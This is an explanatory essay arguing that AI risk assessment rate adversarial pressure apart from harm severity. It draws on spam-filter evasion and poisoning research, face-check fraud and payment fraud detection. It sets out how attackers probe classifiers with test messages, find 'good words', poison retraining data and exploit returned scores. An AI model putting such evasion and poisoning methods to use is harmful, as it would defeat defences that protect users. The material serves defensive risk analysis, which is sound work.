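# Adversarial pressure and harm severity as separate measures of AI risk

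## Two questions about risk: how bad a failure is, and who wants it to happen

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could do and deciding what precautions it needs. Regulators and companies mostly grade a system by how bad its failures would be, which they often infer from the field it is used in, so a medical system ranks high and a film recommender low. Some security practitioners think assessors also need to ask separately whether anyone is trying to make the system fail and, if so, how hard and by what means.

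An agency that pays unemployment benefit might use two AI systems, one to read account numbers from scanned paper forms and another to compare a claimant's face with the photograph on an identity document. A mistake by either costs about one wrongly paid claim. The form reader fails when ink smudges or a seven looks like a one. Nobody profits from causing these errors, because nobody knows beforehand which account will get the money. But a stranger can collect money by fooling the face check, and so has a reason to try.

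The face check, unlike the form reader, has a real counterpart. The verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for state workforce agencies in the second half of 2020, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed images and videos of somebody else. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

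A grade based only on how bad a failure would be rates the two systems the same, so an agency that relied on it would take the same precautions for both. For the form reader, an accuracy test before launch and some spot checks may well be enough. If it misreads one form in a thousand this year, it will probably misread about one in a thousand next year. An error rate of one in a thousand for the face check would hold only until somebody found a mask that fools it and used the mask to file fifty claims.

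Security engineers have had names for this contrast since the 1990s. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, with Satan's, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In a 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier stressed that the opponent tries to make things fail "again and again". One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows why repetition matters. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew money with his own PIN. A card would very rarely have carried a stranger's account number by accident, but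 the thief had found a bypass, a reusable way of getting past a system's defences. He taught it to others, and the bank had to move to fully online processing.

### Where the adversary fits into risk

People usually define risk as a combination of how probable a bad event is and how severe its consequences would be. Harm severity is how bad the consequences are when a system fails, whatever caused the failure. An adversary is anyone who gains from making a system err and adapts their behaviour to cause the error. Adversaries need not be criminals. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users there taught it to produce racist posts, probably just for amusement. Adversarial pressure is the combination of adversaries' motivation to defeat a system, their skill, their access and the number of attempts they have.

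Someone could object at this point that adversarial pressure is already in the definition, as part of the probability. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, build a model in just this way. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning one that its developers have trained to resist manipulated inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, *c*ₙ the cost of an ordinary error, *c*ₐ the cost of a successful attack, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. The expected cost per input is then:

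- ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*
- robust model: [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*](1 − *A* + *z*)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models do equal expected harm when *z* = *pA*. With accuracy *A* at 95% and attacks *p* at 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, to 94.05%, before it becomes the worse choice. If attacks rise to 10% of inputs, it can lose up to 9.5 points. If attacks stay at 1% but each successful one is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, it can lose about 8.7 points.

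Ten times the attacks and ten times the cost per attack come to nearly the same thing, but an assessor still has to estimate pressure and severity separately before multiplying them. Raff and colleagues enter *p* as a constant, which is reasonable for smudged forms because last year's rate is a decent guide to this year's. The rate of attack, however, depends on what there is to gain and on whether the last attempt worked, so the owner's defence changes it. *Schneider on Security*, an essay on trustworthy computing, makes the same distinction. It attributes component failures to natural events such as thunderstorms and stray alpha particles, which occur at rates nobody controls, whereas incentives affect attacks. The rate of attack also varies between systems for reasons that have little to do with severity. Raff and colleagues point out, for example, that a model for internal use is a less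 likely target for evasion than a fraud model that deals with customers.

### How an adversary invalidates a test score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as genuine and forged. Its developers train it on labelled examples and hold some back to test it. If it gets 99% of those right, they expect it to get about 99% of new inputs right too. That expectation is sound as long as the new inputs come from the same statistical distribution as the labelled examples.

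The remaining 1% consists of false positives, which are harmless items wrongly flagged, and false negatives, which are harmful items wrongly let through. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes how false negatives in malware detection can lead to data loss and system outages, while even a fairly low rate of false positives can teach users to ignore warnings. A defender therefore cannot simply make the filter stricter until nothing harmful gets through.

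The data a system receives rarely stays the same. This change over time, called drift, makes the system's training data outdated. Ordinary drift is unintentional, but adversarial drift is caused by people reacting to the system itself. They deliberately break the test's assumption that later inputs will resemble the tested ones, by looking for inputs in the 1% that the system gets wrong and then sending more of them. The test measured how common errors were among ordinary inputs, not how hard they would be to find.

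Evasion means changing an input so that a trained system misjudges it, and an attacker can do this without inside knowledge of the system. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe a simulated example in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. The attacker starts from one sample, submits variations on it, and notes which ones the classifier accepts as legitimate. The attacker then blends the accepted samples, adding small random changes for variety, and uses the results in the attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques similar to this need fewer than 1,000 queries in most cases.

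Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages and the like) had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial samples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The model may not be the weakest point, either. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, expects that attackers will probably get into most such systems through insecure software. Anderson and Needham had similarly found that most security failures in banks and electricity meters came from blunders in design and management. Adversarial pressure therefore applies to the whole system, and a rating based only on the model's mathematics would miss much of it.

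Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can give attackers a way to do this. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the defender retrains on the samples that have drifted furthest from the old data, so an attacker who can produce such samples may be able to supply part of the next training set.

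### Cattell's comment on the NIST draft

In 2022 NIST took comments on the second draft of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One of them, Sven Cattell's *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs* (2022), sets out the practitioners' case briefly and clearly. Cattell had built the training pipeline for the malware model at the software company Elastic, and in 2018 he founded AI Village, an AI security community, though the comment gives his own opinions and not the group's. He accepted that the draft dealt well with large, expensive models. But most models, he wrote, are small and disposable, and their owners retrain them on data that keeps shifting. He argued that the draft ignored the long experience of companies that run such models against spammers and malware authors, where bypasses are "inevitable" and the work consists of noticing and closing them.

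Cattell proposed measuring time-to-bypass, which is how long adversaries need to find a bypass after a system is deployed or updated, and response time, which is how long the defender needs to notice a bypass and close it. Suppose a company replaces its model every 30 days, adversaries need 20 days to find a bypass, and the company needs 3 days to close it. The system is open to attack for 3 days out of 30. If adversaries need only 5 days and start searching again after each repair, it is open for 10 days. It is also open for 10 days if adversaries still need 20 days but the company takes 10 to respond.

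Neither measure involves harm severity. A spam filter and a hospital's malware scanner could have identical values on both. Time-to-bypass reflects the quality of the defence as well as adversarial pressure, and a system that nobody has tried to attack will have an excellent record, so the measure is informative only alongside some knowledge of who has been trying. Time-to-bypass can also shrink when the defence hasn't changed. The security vendor Sophos (2026) reports that one criminal group used AI agents to refine ways past endpoint detection software faster than a human developer, who would have needed weeks.

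Response time matters even where nobody is attacking. Cattell's example is Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI and Microsoft that recommended insecure code; the companies took months to respond to the people who reported it. In a later post, *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, he attributes the delay to the lack of a practical fix. Much old open-source C code contains memory errors, and the engineers saw no options except removing that code from the training data or repairing it. Cattell asks vendors to promise a level of performance, a way for outsiders to measure it, and a time limit for fixing problems. With ordinary software, the finder of a flaw customarily tells the vendor first and publishes after the vendor has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed an equivalent for machine learning because the existing channels had little precedent for such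 flaws, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) still finds precedent lacking for many of them.

The comment also warns that two of the draft's recommendations can weaken a defence. One is robustness training, in which developers add manipulated examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. It is well established that this tends to reduce accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off inherent. Cattell goes further, writing that in malware detection it can let attackers bypass a defence sooner, and that nearly all security data scientists have rejected it. He cites research for the loss of accuracy, but only his experience supports the stronger claims. Raff and colleagues also advise most companies against robust models, but because attacks are too rare, or cheaper defences too good, to justify the expense.

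A system that explains its decisions also shows an adversary what to change. In *Comments from AI Vulnerability Database on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Majumdar, Butters and Cattell give the example of deepfake detection, where a tool that explains how it caught a fake will probably help someone make a better one. Even a numerical score can help an adversary. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email filter by training a copy of its model, and Cattell's later post attributes their success to the filter returning more information than necessary.

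A single risk grade does the most damage when an assessor must decide whether a system's decisions should be explained to the people they affect. Someone misjudged by a diagnostic system needs to know why, and where nobody is trying to fool the system, an explanation poses little security risk. Explaining why the benefit agency's face check rejected someone would help impostors pass it. An assessor who knows only that both systems could do serious harm cannot tell which system's decisions should be explained.

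Another commenter on the draft, Neelou, independently reached a similar view. Neelou wrote in *Adversa AI expert feedback for the NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft* that security is unlike the other risks on NIST's list because it concerns people motivated to compromise the system, and asked for a separate step to identify them. Neelou's company sells AI security, so it had a financial interest in the recommendation.

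### Is adversarial drift only faster drift?

One passage in Cattell's comment counts against the argument. He lists systems that drift without an adversary. Recommenders drift as tastes change, financial models as regulations change, and the vision models in self-driving cars as new vehicles appear. He writes, "The only difference is the speed." Malware models need retraining every month and spam models perhaps every week, while other data may change more slowly. Taken literally, this makes adversarial pressure a matter of how often to retrain. A company could choose the right interval from its own performance figures without ever asking who was trying to make the model fail.

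Sethi and Kantardzic hold the opposite view. They write that in adversarial drift only the malicious items change, and that the change depends on which model the defender has deployed and always aims to make that model fail. Their experiments use attacks they generated themselves, so these features are partly built in, and the experiments cannot show how often real drift has them. The distinction would still matter in practice, because most work on drift, according to *Learn to Adapt* (2022), deals with the non-adversarial sort and assumes clean data, a known direction of change and immediate feedback on errors. None of these is likely when people are trying to evade a filter. Cattell's own description of malware also fits poorly with his remark about speed. He writes that false positives stay low throughout a model's life, while false negatives jump a few months after deployment, once a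 bypass has spread.

The two views lead to different predictions. If speed is the only difference, a model's errors should grow steadily as its training data ages, two models trained on the same data should age at about the same rate, and retraining should restore the accuracy of either one. If adversaries matter in their own right, errors should rise in jumps, and most of the new ones should be false negatives. The rise should also depend on which model is in service, because that is the one people are studying, and each new release should start a new search for a bypass.

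## Spam filtering: low harm per message, constant attack

Email is a good place to test these predictions, because spammers have been working against filters that learn for more than twenty years. One mistake does very little harm, since deleting an advertisement for pills takes about a second. The sender has little at stake either. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) puts the cost of sending a million messages at as little as $200, or about $13 per response at the best response rate it gives, 15 per million.

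### How a word-based filter scores a message

Graham, a programmer, spent about six months writing rules to detect particular features of spam. Simple rules worked well at first. Blocking every message that contained "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. He then switched to a Bayesian filter, which uses word counts from past mail to estimate the probability that a new message is spam.

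His filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. Let *b* be the number of times a word occurs in the spam, *g* the number of times it occurs in the legitimate mail, and *B* and *G* the number of messages in each collection. The word's spam probability is then:

- *p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

Graham doubled the count of each word's occurrences in legitimate mail to reduce false positives. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail gets a spam probability of 0.91, whereas it would get 0.95 without the doubling. He kept all probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave unfamiliar words 0.4.

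When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

- *P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)]

The filter treats the message as spam if *P* is above 0.9. The calculation is easier to follow in odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), because the odds of the fifteen words multiply. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A word with a probability of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99, and a word with a probability of 0.01 divides them by 99.

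One spam Graham received contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of 0.99, along with innocent words such as "shortest" and "sorry". Its odds of being spam were about 9.3 to 1, a score of 0.90, so the filter barely caught it. If the sender had added "perl", the name of a programming language, which had a probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail, it would have replaced "valuable", the weakest of the fifteen words used in the score. Removing "valuable" lowers the odds to 2 to 1, and adding "perl" divides them by 99, giving a score of 0.02.

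A more blatant spam, in which all fifteen words have a probability of 0.99, needs more disguise. The sender has to replace eight of the fifteen with words at 0.01:

| Innocent words among the fifteen | Odds of spam | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99¹⁵ to 1 | almost 1 |
| 7 | 99 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |

Graham thought that anyone proposing a spam filter should ask how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how it worked. He expected them to do badly against his, because each user's filter would learn from that user's own mail. For example, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for emailing him, and spammers had no way of knowing that. He reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. But the senders of the mail he tested had so far had little reason to try to evade such a filter.

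### What a spammer gains by testing the filter

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks on the POPFile filter, which he presented at a conference at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam and sent it without any feedback on whether it was delivered. Only 0.04% of the messages got through. In the second, he included a remote image to detect which messages were delivered, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added to those messages. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam through.

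Those words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A participant in *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The words would probably have been useless against anyone else, which supports Graham's case for personal filters. Graham-Cumming noted that switching off remote images stops the attack, because the spammer can no longer learn which messages arrived.

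A filter that serves many users is a more attractive target, since one list of words works on all of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested two such filters, trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was a naive Bayes filter, related to Graham's. The other used maximum entropy, a method that sets all the word weights together to best separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

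Without feedback from the filter, adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so many spammers were already using them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. A spammer who could send test messages did better still. The search starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes a word at a time until it has an accepted message and a blocked message that differ by a single word. The spammer then adds dictionary words one by one to the blocked message, which is barely over the spam threshold. Any word that gets it accepted is a good word. A longer version of the search also ranks the good words by strength.

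| Spammer's access | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Short search | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Long search | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The spammer's motive and the spam itself are the same in every row, but a spammer who can test the filter needs far fewer words to disguise the spam. The number falls from 149 to 9 for the maximum entropy filter and from 112 to 29 for naive Bayes, so any estimate of adversarial pressure should include access to the filter. Access also changes which filter is better. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on the ordinary test and was slightly harder to beat blind, but it was much easier to beat for a spammer who could test it. Someone choosing on test accuracy alone would therefore have picked the filter that was more vulnerable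 to a spammer with access.

Whether so many tests are worthwhile depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million spams through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A large webmail provider is in the worst position because it has the most recipients and a spammer can open an account there and send himself the test messages.

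### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter respond to each other. The filter gains points for correct decisions and loses points for errors, and it loses far more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message delivered and loses one point for each word he adds to disguise it. He knows the filter's word weights, so he adds the fewest words that will get the message through, or leaves it unchanged if the disguise would lose him more points than delivery would gain.

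Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who disguises messages to evade a filter, using 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the spams before the attack and all 481 after it. They then adapted the filter to the attack. For each message that looked innocent, the new filter calculated which spams the spammer would have turned into that message and counted their probability as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spams and flagged no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had flagged two. False positives fell because a spammer who disguises everything rarely sends plain spam, so a message that looks like plain spam may well be legitimate.

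Real spammers and filter developers know less about each other's costs and methods than the players in the experiment did, so the experiment probably overstates the filter's recovery. Even there, the recovery did not last. As the game continued, the words the spammer had added became signs of spam, so he dropped them. When they began to look innocent again, he went back to them, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

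Another, smaller experiment by Dalvi and colleagues bears on whether adversarial drift differs from ordinary drift only in speed. They took filters trained on the linguistics list and tested them on another collection, whose legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. A complete change of subject matter thus did little damage, whereas up to twenty well-chosen words per message had defeated the ordinary filter completely. Two small collections are thin evidence, but speed cannot account for the difference, because both changes happened all at once. Lowd and Meek's results point the same way, since they show that how fast a filter fails depends partly on which filter the spammer has studied. Of their four sources of words, a collection of Reuters articles was the best for a blind attack on naive Bayes and the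 worst for attacking maximum entropy.

### Turning retraining against the filter

Attackers can poison spam filters that retrain on recent mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how to do this to SpamBayes, a popular free filter. The attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary vocabulary. The victim correctly labels them as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues added 101 such messages, each containing 90,000 common words from Usenet discussions, to a training set of 10,000 messages. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An owner would probably switch it off, which would let all the spam in.

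A contractor could use the same method to hide a rival's bid by sending the customer spam full of words that the bid is likely to contain. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

The 1% figure understates the first attack because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as everything else in it. Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards any that make it noticeably worse. In a small trial, this defence caught every message from the first attack and flagged no ordinary spam, but it could not identify the messages aimed at a single bid, because they did no damage until the bid arrived.

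Spammers seem to have shown little interest in this kind of attack at the time. Mason (2008) reported in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, not having seen them use it. Graham-Cumming had already found another way to poison a Bayesian filter, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered.

Poisoning the training data became more attractive once large providers began learning from their users' clicks. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences, describes spammers reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Gmail saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These spammers wanted the filter to let spam through, whereas Nelson and colleagues' attacker wanted it to block legitimate mail. The reporting button let them label training data without breaking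 into Google's systems. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, and comparing each new model with the previous one before release.

### How defenders respond

Lowd and Meek found only one remedy that worked, frequent retraining. The long search had cut the amount of spam the maximum entropy filter blocked by 99.94%, and retraining on examples of the attack brought it back to within 1% of its original level. But the spammer in that experiment did not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. The defence therefore depends on response time being short compared with time-to-bypass.

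Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls that many developers had hoped to avoid this race and expected Bayesian filters to adapt to spammers by themselves, but that they still had to keep countering spammers' new tactics.

Developers also rely on evidence that is hard to fake. A spammer can easily change the words in a message, but changing where the mail comes from means finding new servers, addresses and accounts. Graham had guessed that message headers, which record the route a message took, would be harder to disguise than its text. According to Bursztein, Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system so that a spammer has to get past all of them at once. Bursztein also advises giving attackers little feedback, delaying it, and limiting how often they can test. Attackers respond to such limits by buying accounts and internet addresses on black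 markets, so testing continues but costs them money.

Filter developers have to be cautious about false positives, which are legitimate messages flagged as spam. Graham judged that for most users losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam, and Dalvi and colleagues penalized false positives 10 to 1,000 times as heavily as missed spam. Graham also noticed that false positives become more dangerous as a filter improves, because people stop looking in the spam folder. This caution helps spammers. Lowd and Meek had set their filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a rate inflated by labelling mistakes. When they tried 5%, the filters became easier to beat.

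### Spam and phishing in 2025 and 2026

Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. At 99.9%, about 14 million unwanted messages a day would still arrive. The true number is hard to know because a provider can count a missed message only after someone recognises it as unwanted.

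Microsoft flagged 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise* (2026), and 7.6 billion in the second, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise at the end of the third quarter.

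Attackers also changed their methods within the year. Early in 2026 they were turning to QR codes, which hide a link inside an image, and to fake CAPTCHA pages, which imitate the tests that tell people from bots. By the third quarter, QR code use was declining and phishing behind CAPTCHAs had recovered. Attackers also sent mail through legitimate platforms, which a filter cannot block outright without blocking a lot of genuine mail.

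Much of this pressure came from Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that criminals rented by subscription. At its peak, it accounted for roughly 62% of the phishing that Microsoft was blocking, according to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026). In early March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several companies disrupted its infrastructure. Attacks linked to it had risen 44% in February, and Microsoft recorded a 15% fall in March. The operators then left their previous hosting company and moved many of their sites to Russian web addresses, and SC Media reports a partial recovery. Ordinary drift, such as a change in tastes, has no supplier to shut down, so an owner who treated Tycoon2FA as fast drift would have retrained the filter and overlooked the option of disrupting the service.

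Some attackers now write messages that contain almost nothing to detect. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Microsoft counted 10.7 million such attacks in the first quarter of 2026, and in 82% to 84% of them the first message was just friendly conversation, according to Digital Today. Graham predicted in 2002 that good filters would reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link, and he expected such messages to sell very little. That was reasonable to expect of advertisers, but a fraudster trying to win someone's trust doesn't need to sell anything in the first message.

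Language models make bland, plausible text easy to produce. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer might use one to turn a list of good words into sentences. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that researchers from Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote about 51% of spam. They calibrated their detectors on email sent before ChatGPT came out, which people had almost certainly written. Attackers also appear to use AI to test which wordings get past defences and attract more clicks, according to Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals*. Lowd and Meek's search was similar, but it tested single words rather than whole messages.

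The effect on filters is less clear. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that the same researchers found attackers mainly polishing their text and keeping their old tactics, and that one researcher, Asaf Cidon, saw no cause for worry as long as AI-written spam remained text. Defenders also use language models. Google trained one on spam, phishing and malware, and says in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that it blocks 20% more spam as a result.

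AI may matter more after a message is delivered. Recipients clicked on 54% of AI-written phishing emails and 12% of conventional ones, according to Microsoft's 2025 defence report, as cited in SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*. If each delivered message brings in more money, attackers can afford more attempts against the filter, even if the filter is as good as before.

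### A low-consequence task under heavy attack

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed dividing work between people and machines according to the machine's confidence and the severity of the consequences. He gave spam filtering as an example of a task to leave to the machine, with high confidence and low consequences. He was surely right that a machine should do it, since nobody could read 10 million messages a minute. But the confidence stays high only while engineers keep retraining the models and closing bypasses, and a grade based on consequences does not show that the system needs this work.

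A phishing message can do far more harm than wasting a second of its recipient's time. Microsoft links Tycoon2FA to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023, and a careful assessor would rate a filter's harm severity higher because of phishing. But spammers were already attacking filters by 2004, breaking up suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones, when most spam was still a sales pitch and a missed message usually took only a moment to delete. They attacked because each attempt cost a fiftieth of a cent and a handful of buyers per million messages could cover the expense. Few AI systems have faced heavier or more persistent pressure, and it began when a single error usually did almost no harm.

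## Payment fraud detection: attackers who test, learn and move elsewhere

People recognise most spam as soon as they open it, so the owner of a spam filter can learn about a missed message the same day. A bank may not learn about a missed fraud for weeks, until the cardholder reads a statement and complains. By then the thief has the goods and has probably tried the same method again.

### One payment's path through a fraud detector

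Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner runs every day. Suppose a thief buys headphones online with stolen card details. The first checks take milliseconds and include whether the card is active and the account has enough money. The system then applies blocking rules, which investigators write by hand. One rule might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. The rules must almost never stop a genuine customer, so they catch only obvious fraud. If the payment passes, the bank authorises it and the shop sends the headphones.

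The system then adds information about the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the places of recent purchases, and a trained classifier estimates the probability of fraud. Handwritten rules also assign scores, such as 0.95 if the previous payment came from another continent less than an hour before. A score above the threshold raises an alert, but investigators have time for only some of them. They phone the cardholder and label the payment as genuine or fraudulent. If it is fraudulent, they block the card and check its other recent payments.

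A payment with a low score stays unlabelled until the cardholder disputes it or a set period passes, perhaps a month. If the cardholder doesn't dispute it in that time, the system counts it as genuine and adds it to the training data. Any fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed is therefore labelled as genuine in that data.

In some systems, a risk score affects which checks a payment must pass before it goes through. EU rules generally require strong customer authentication, in which customers prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. Banks with low fraud rates may skip this for online payments they judge safe using risk analysis. Payments exempted this way made up about 29% of remote card payments without strong authentication in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment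 Fraud*.

### Rare fraud, late labels and selective feedback

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested their classifiers on two datasets, from 2013 and 2014–2015, with more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders in total. Fraud made up 0.19% of payments in the first and 0.24% in the second. The second dataset has about 185,000 payments a day, about 440 of them fraudulent, so a model that labelled every payment genuine would be right 99.76% of the time. A detector that caught 95% of the frauds but also flagged 1% of genuine payments would raise about 420 correct alerts and 1,850 false ones a day.

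The experiments assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so the useful measure was how many of the 100 cards that a classifier ranked as riskiest had really suffered fraud. They also assumed that all other labels arrived a week late. The classifiers differed in which labels they learned from:

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013 | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–2015 |
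| --- | --- | --- |
| All payments, a week late | 21 | 25 |
| All payments, no delay (impossible in practice) | 25 | 30 |
| Investigators' feedback only | 32 | 32 |
| Feedback and late labels in one pool | 22 | 25 |
| Feedback and late labels in separate classifiers, scores averaged | 35 | 37 |

With labels a week late, the classifier found four or five fewer fraudulent cards in every 100 checked. The investigators' feedback was recent and had a much higher share of fraud than ordinary payments do, and a classifier trained only on it beat even the one whose labels arrived sooner than is possible in practice. Combining the feedback with the late labels in one training set removed this advantage, because the late labels vastly outnumbered it. Training a separate classifier on each and averaging their scores worked best.

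But investigators mostly learn the truth about cards that the system has already flagged, so they provide little feedback on fraud that looks like ordinary spending. A classifier trained on their feedback becomes good at distinguishing fraud from other suspicious-looking payments, but less good with other payments. Given one random fraudulent payment and one random genuine payment from 2014–2015, it scored the fraudulent one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the classifier that promptly received labels for all payments.

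Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rejected as impractical the obvious remedy of having investigators check some payments that look harmless, because every such check leaves a risky card unchecked. Fraud is also so rare that, at a rate of 0.24%, ten random checks a day would find about one fraud every six weeks. A standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators seldom see, also failed. It lowered the feedback classifier's result for 2014–2015 from 32 fraudulent cards per 100 to 26, because it gave the least weight to the payments that looked most like fraud.

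These datasets can also be used to test how fast a fraud model goes out of date. With labels arriving fifteen days late, a classifier that retrained every day found 24 fraudulent cards per 100 in 2014–2015, and one that never retrained found 23 over the same ten months. A classifier with prompt labels found 31. Most of the drop came from the fifteen-day delay, and months without retraining added little to it. That would fit fraud that comes in short campaigns, each over before its labels arrive. In 2013, however, the corresponding figures were 24, 20 and 27, which looks more like a steady decline.

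Neither dataset shows how much of the change was adversarial, because customers' habits also changed, for example during holidays, and the experiments measured both kinds of drift together. The experiments showed nothing like the sudden collapse of the spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation. Most of the thieves behind the fraudulent payments probably weren't studying this model, and unlike the simulated spammer, they couldn't see its weights.

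### The thief gets an answer first

A thief learns within seconds whether a payment has passed the first checks, because the shop either accepts the card or refuses it. If the fraud detection model also misses the payment, the bank has to wait for the cardholder to report it, so its response time depends partly on how often customers read their statements. Meanwhile, the thief can repeat whatever worked. Suppose a group uses a bypass for fifty payments a day at €76 each, the average value of a fraudulent card payment in the EBA and ECB's data for 2024. The group steals €26,600 if the bank needs a week to notice and close the bypass, and €114,000 if it needs thirty days.

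Thieves can use a small payment to test whether a stolen card still works, and neither the bank nor the cardholder is likely to examine it closely. The EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters test large volumes of card numbers, and that some keep amounts low to avoid detection or strong authentication. A bank that recognises a test can block the card before the thief makes an expensive purchase.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes limits on the thief's advantage. When a payment is accepted, the thief doesn't learn how the model classified it afterwards. The thief finds out only if the card stops working, and by then may have made several payments and cannot tell which one exposed the fraud. The detector treats each card differently according to its history, so what the thief learns from one card may not apply to the next. The thief also risks losing a card with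 every test. A thief with unlimited cards could avoid most of these problems by using each card once.

The supply of stolen cards is therefore part of adversarial pressure, and defenders can reduce that supply. In 2025 the intelligence unit of UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, recovered about 2.8 million compromised card numbers and passed them to the banks that issued them, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

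### From copied cards to deceived customers
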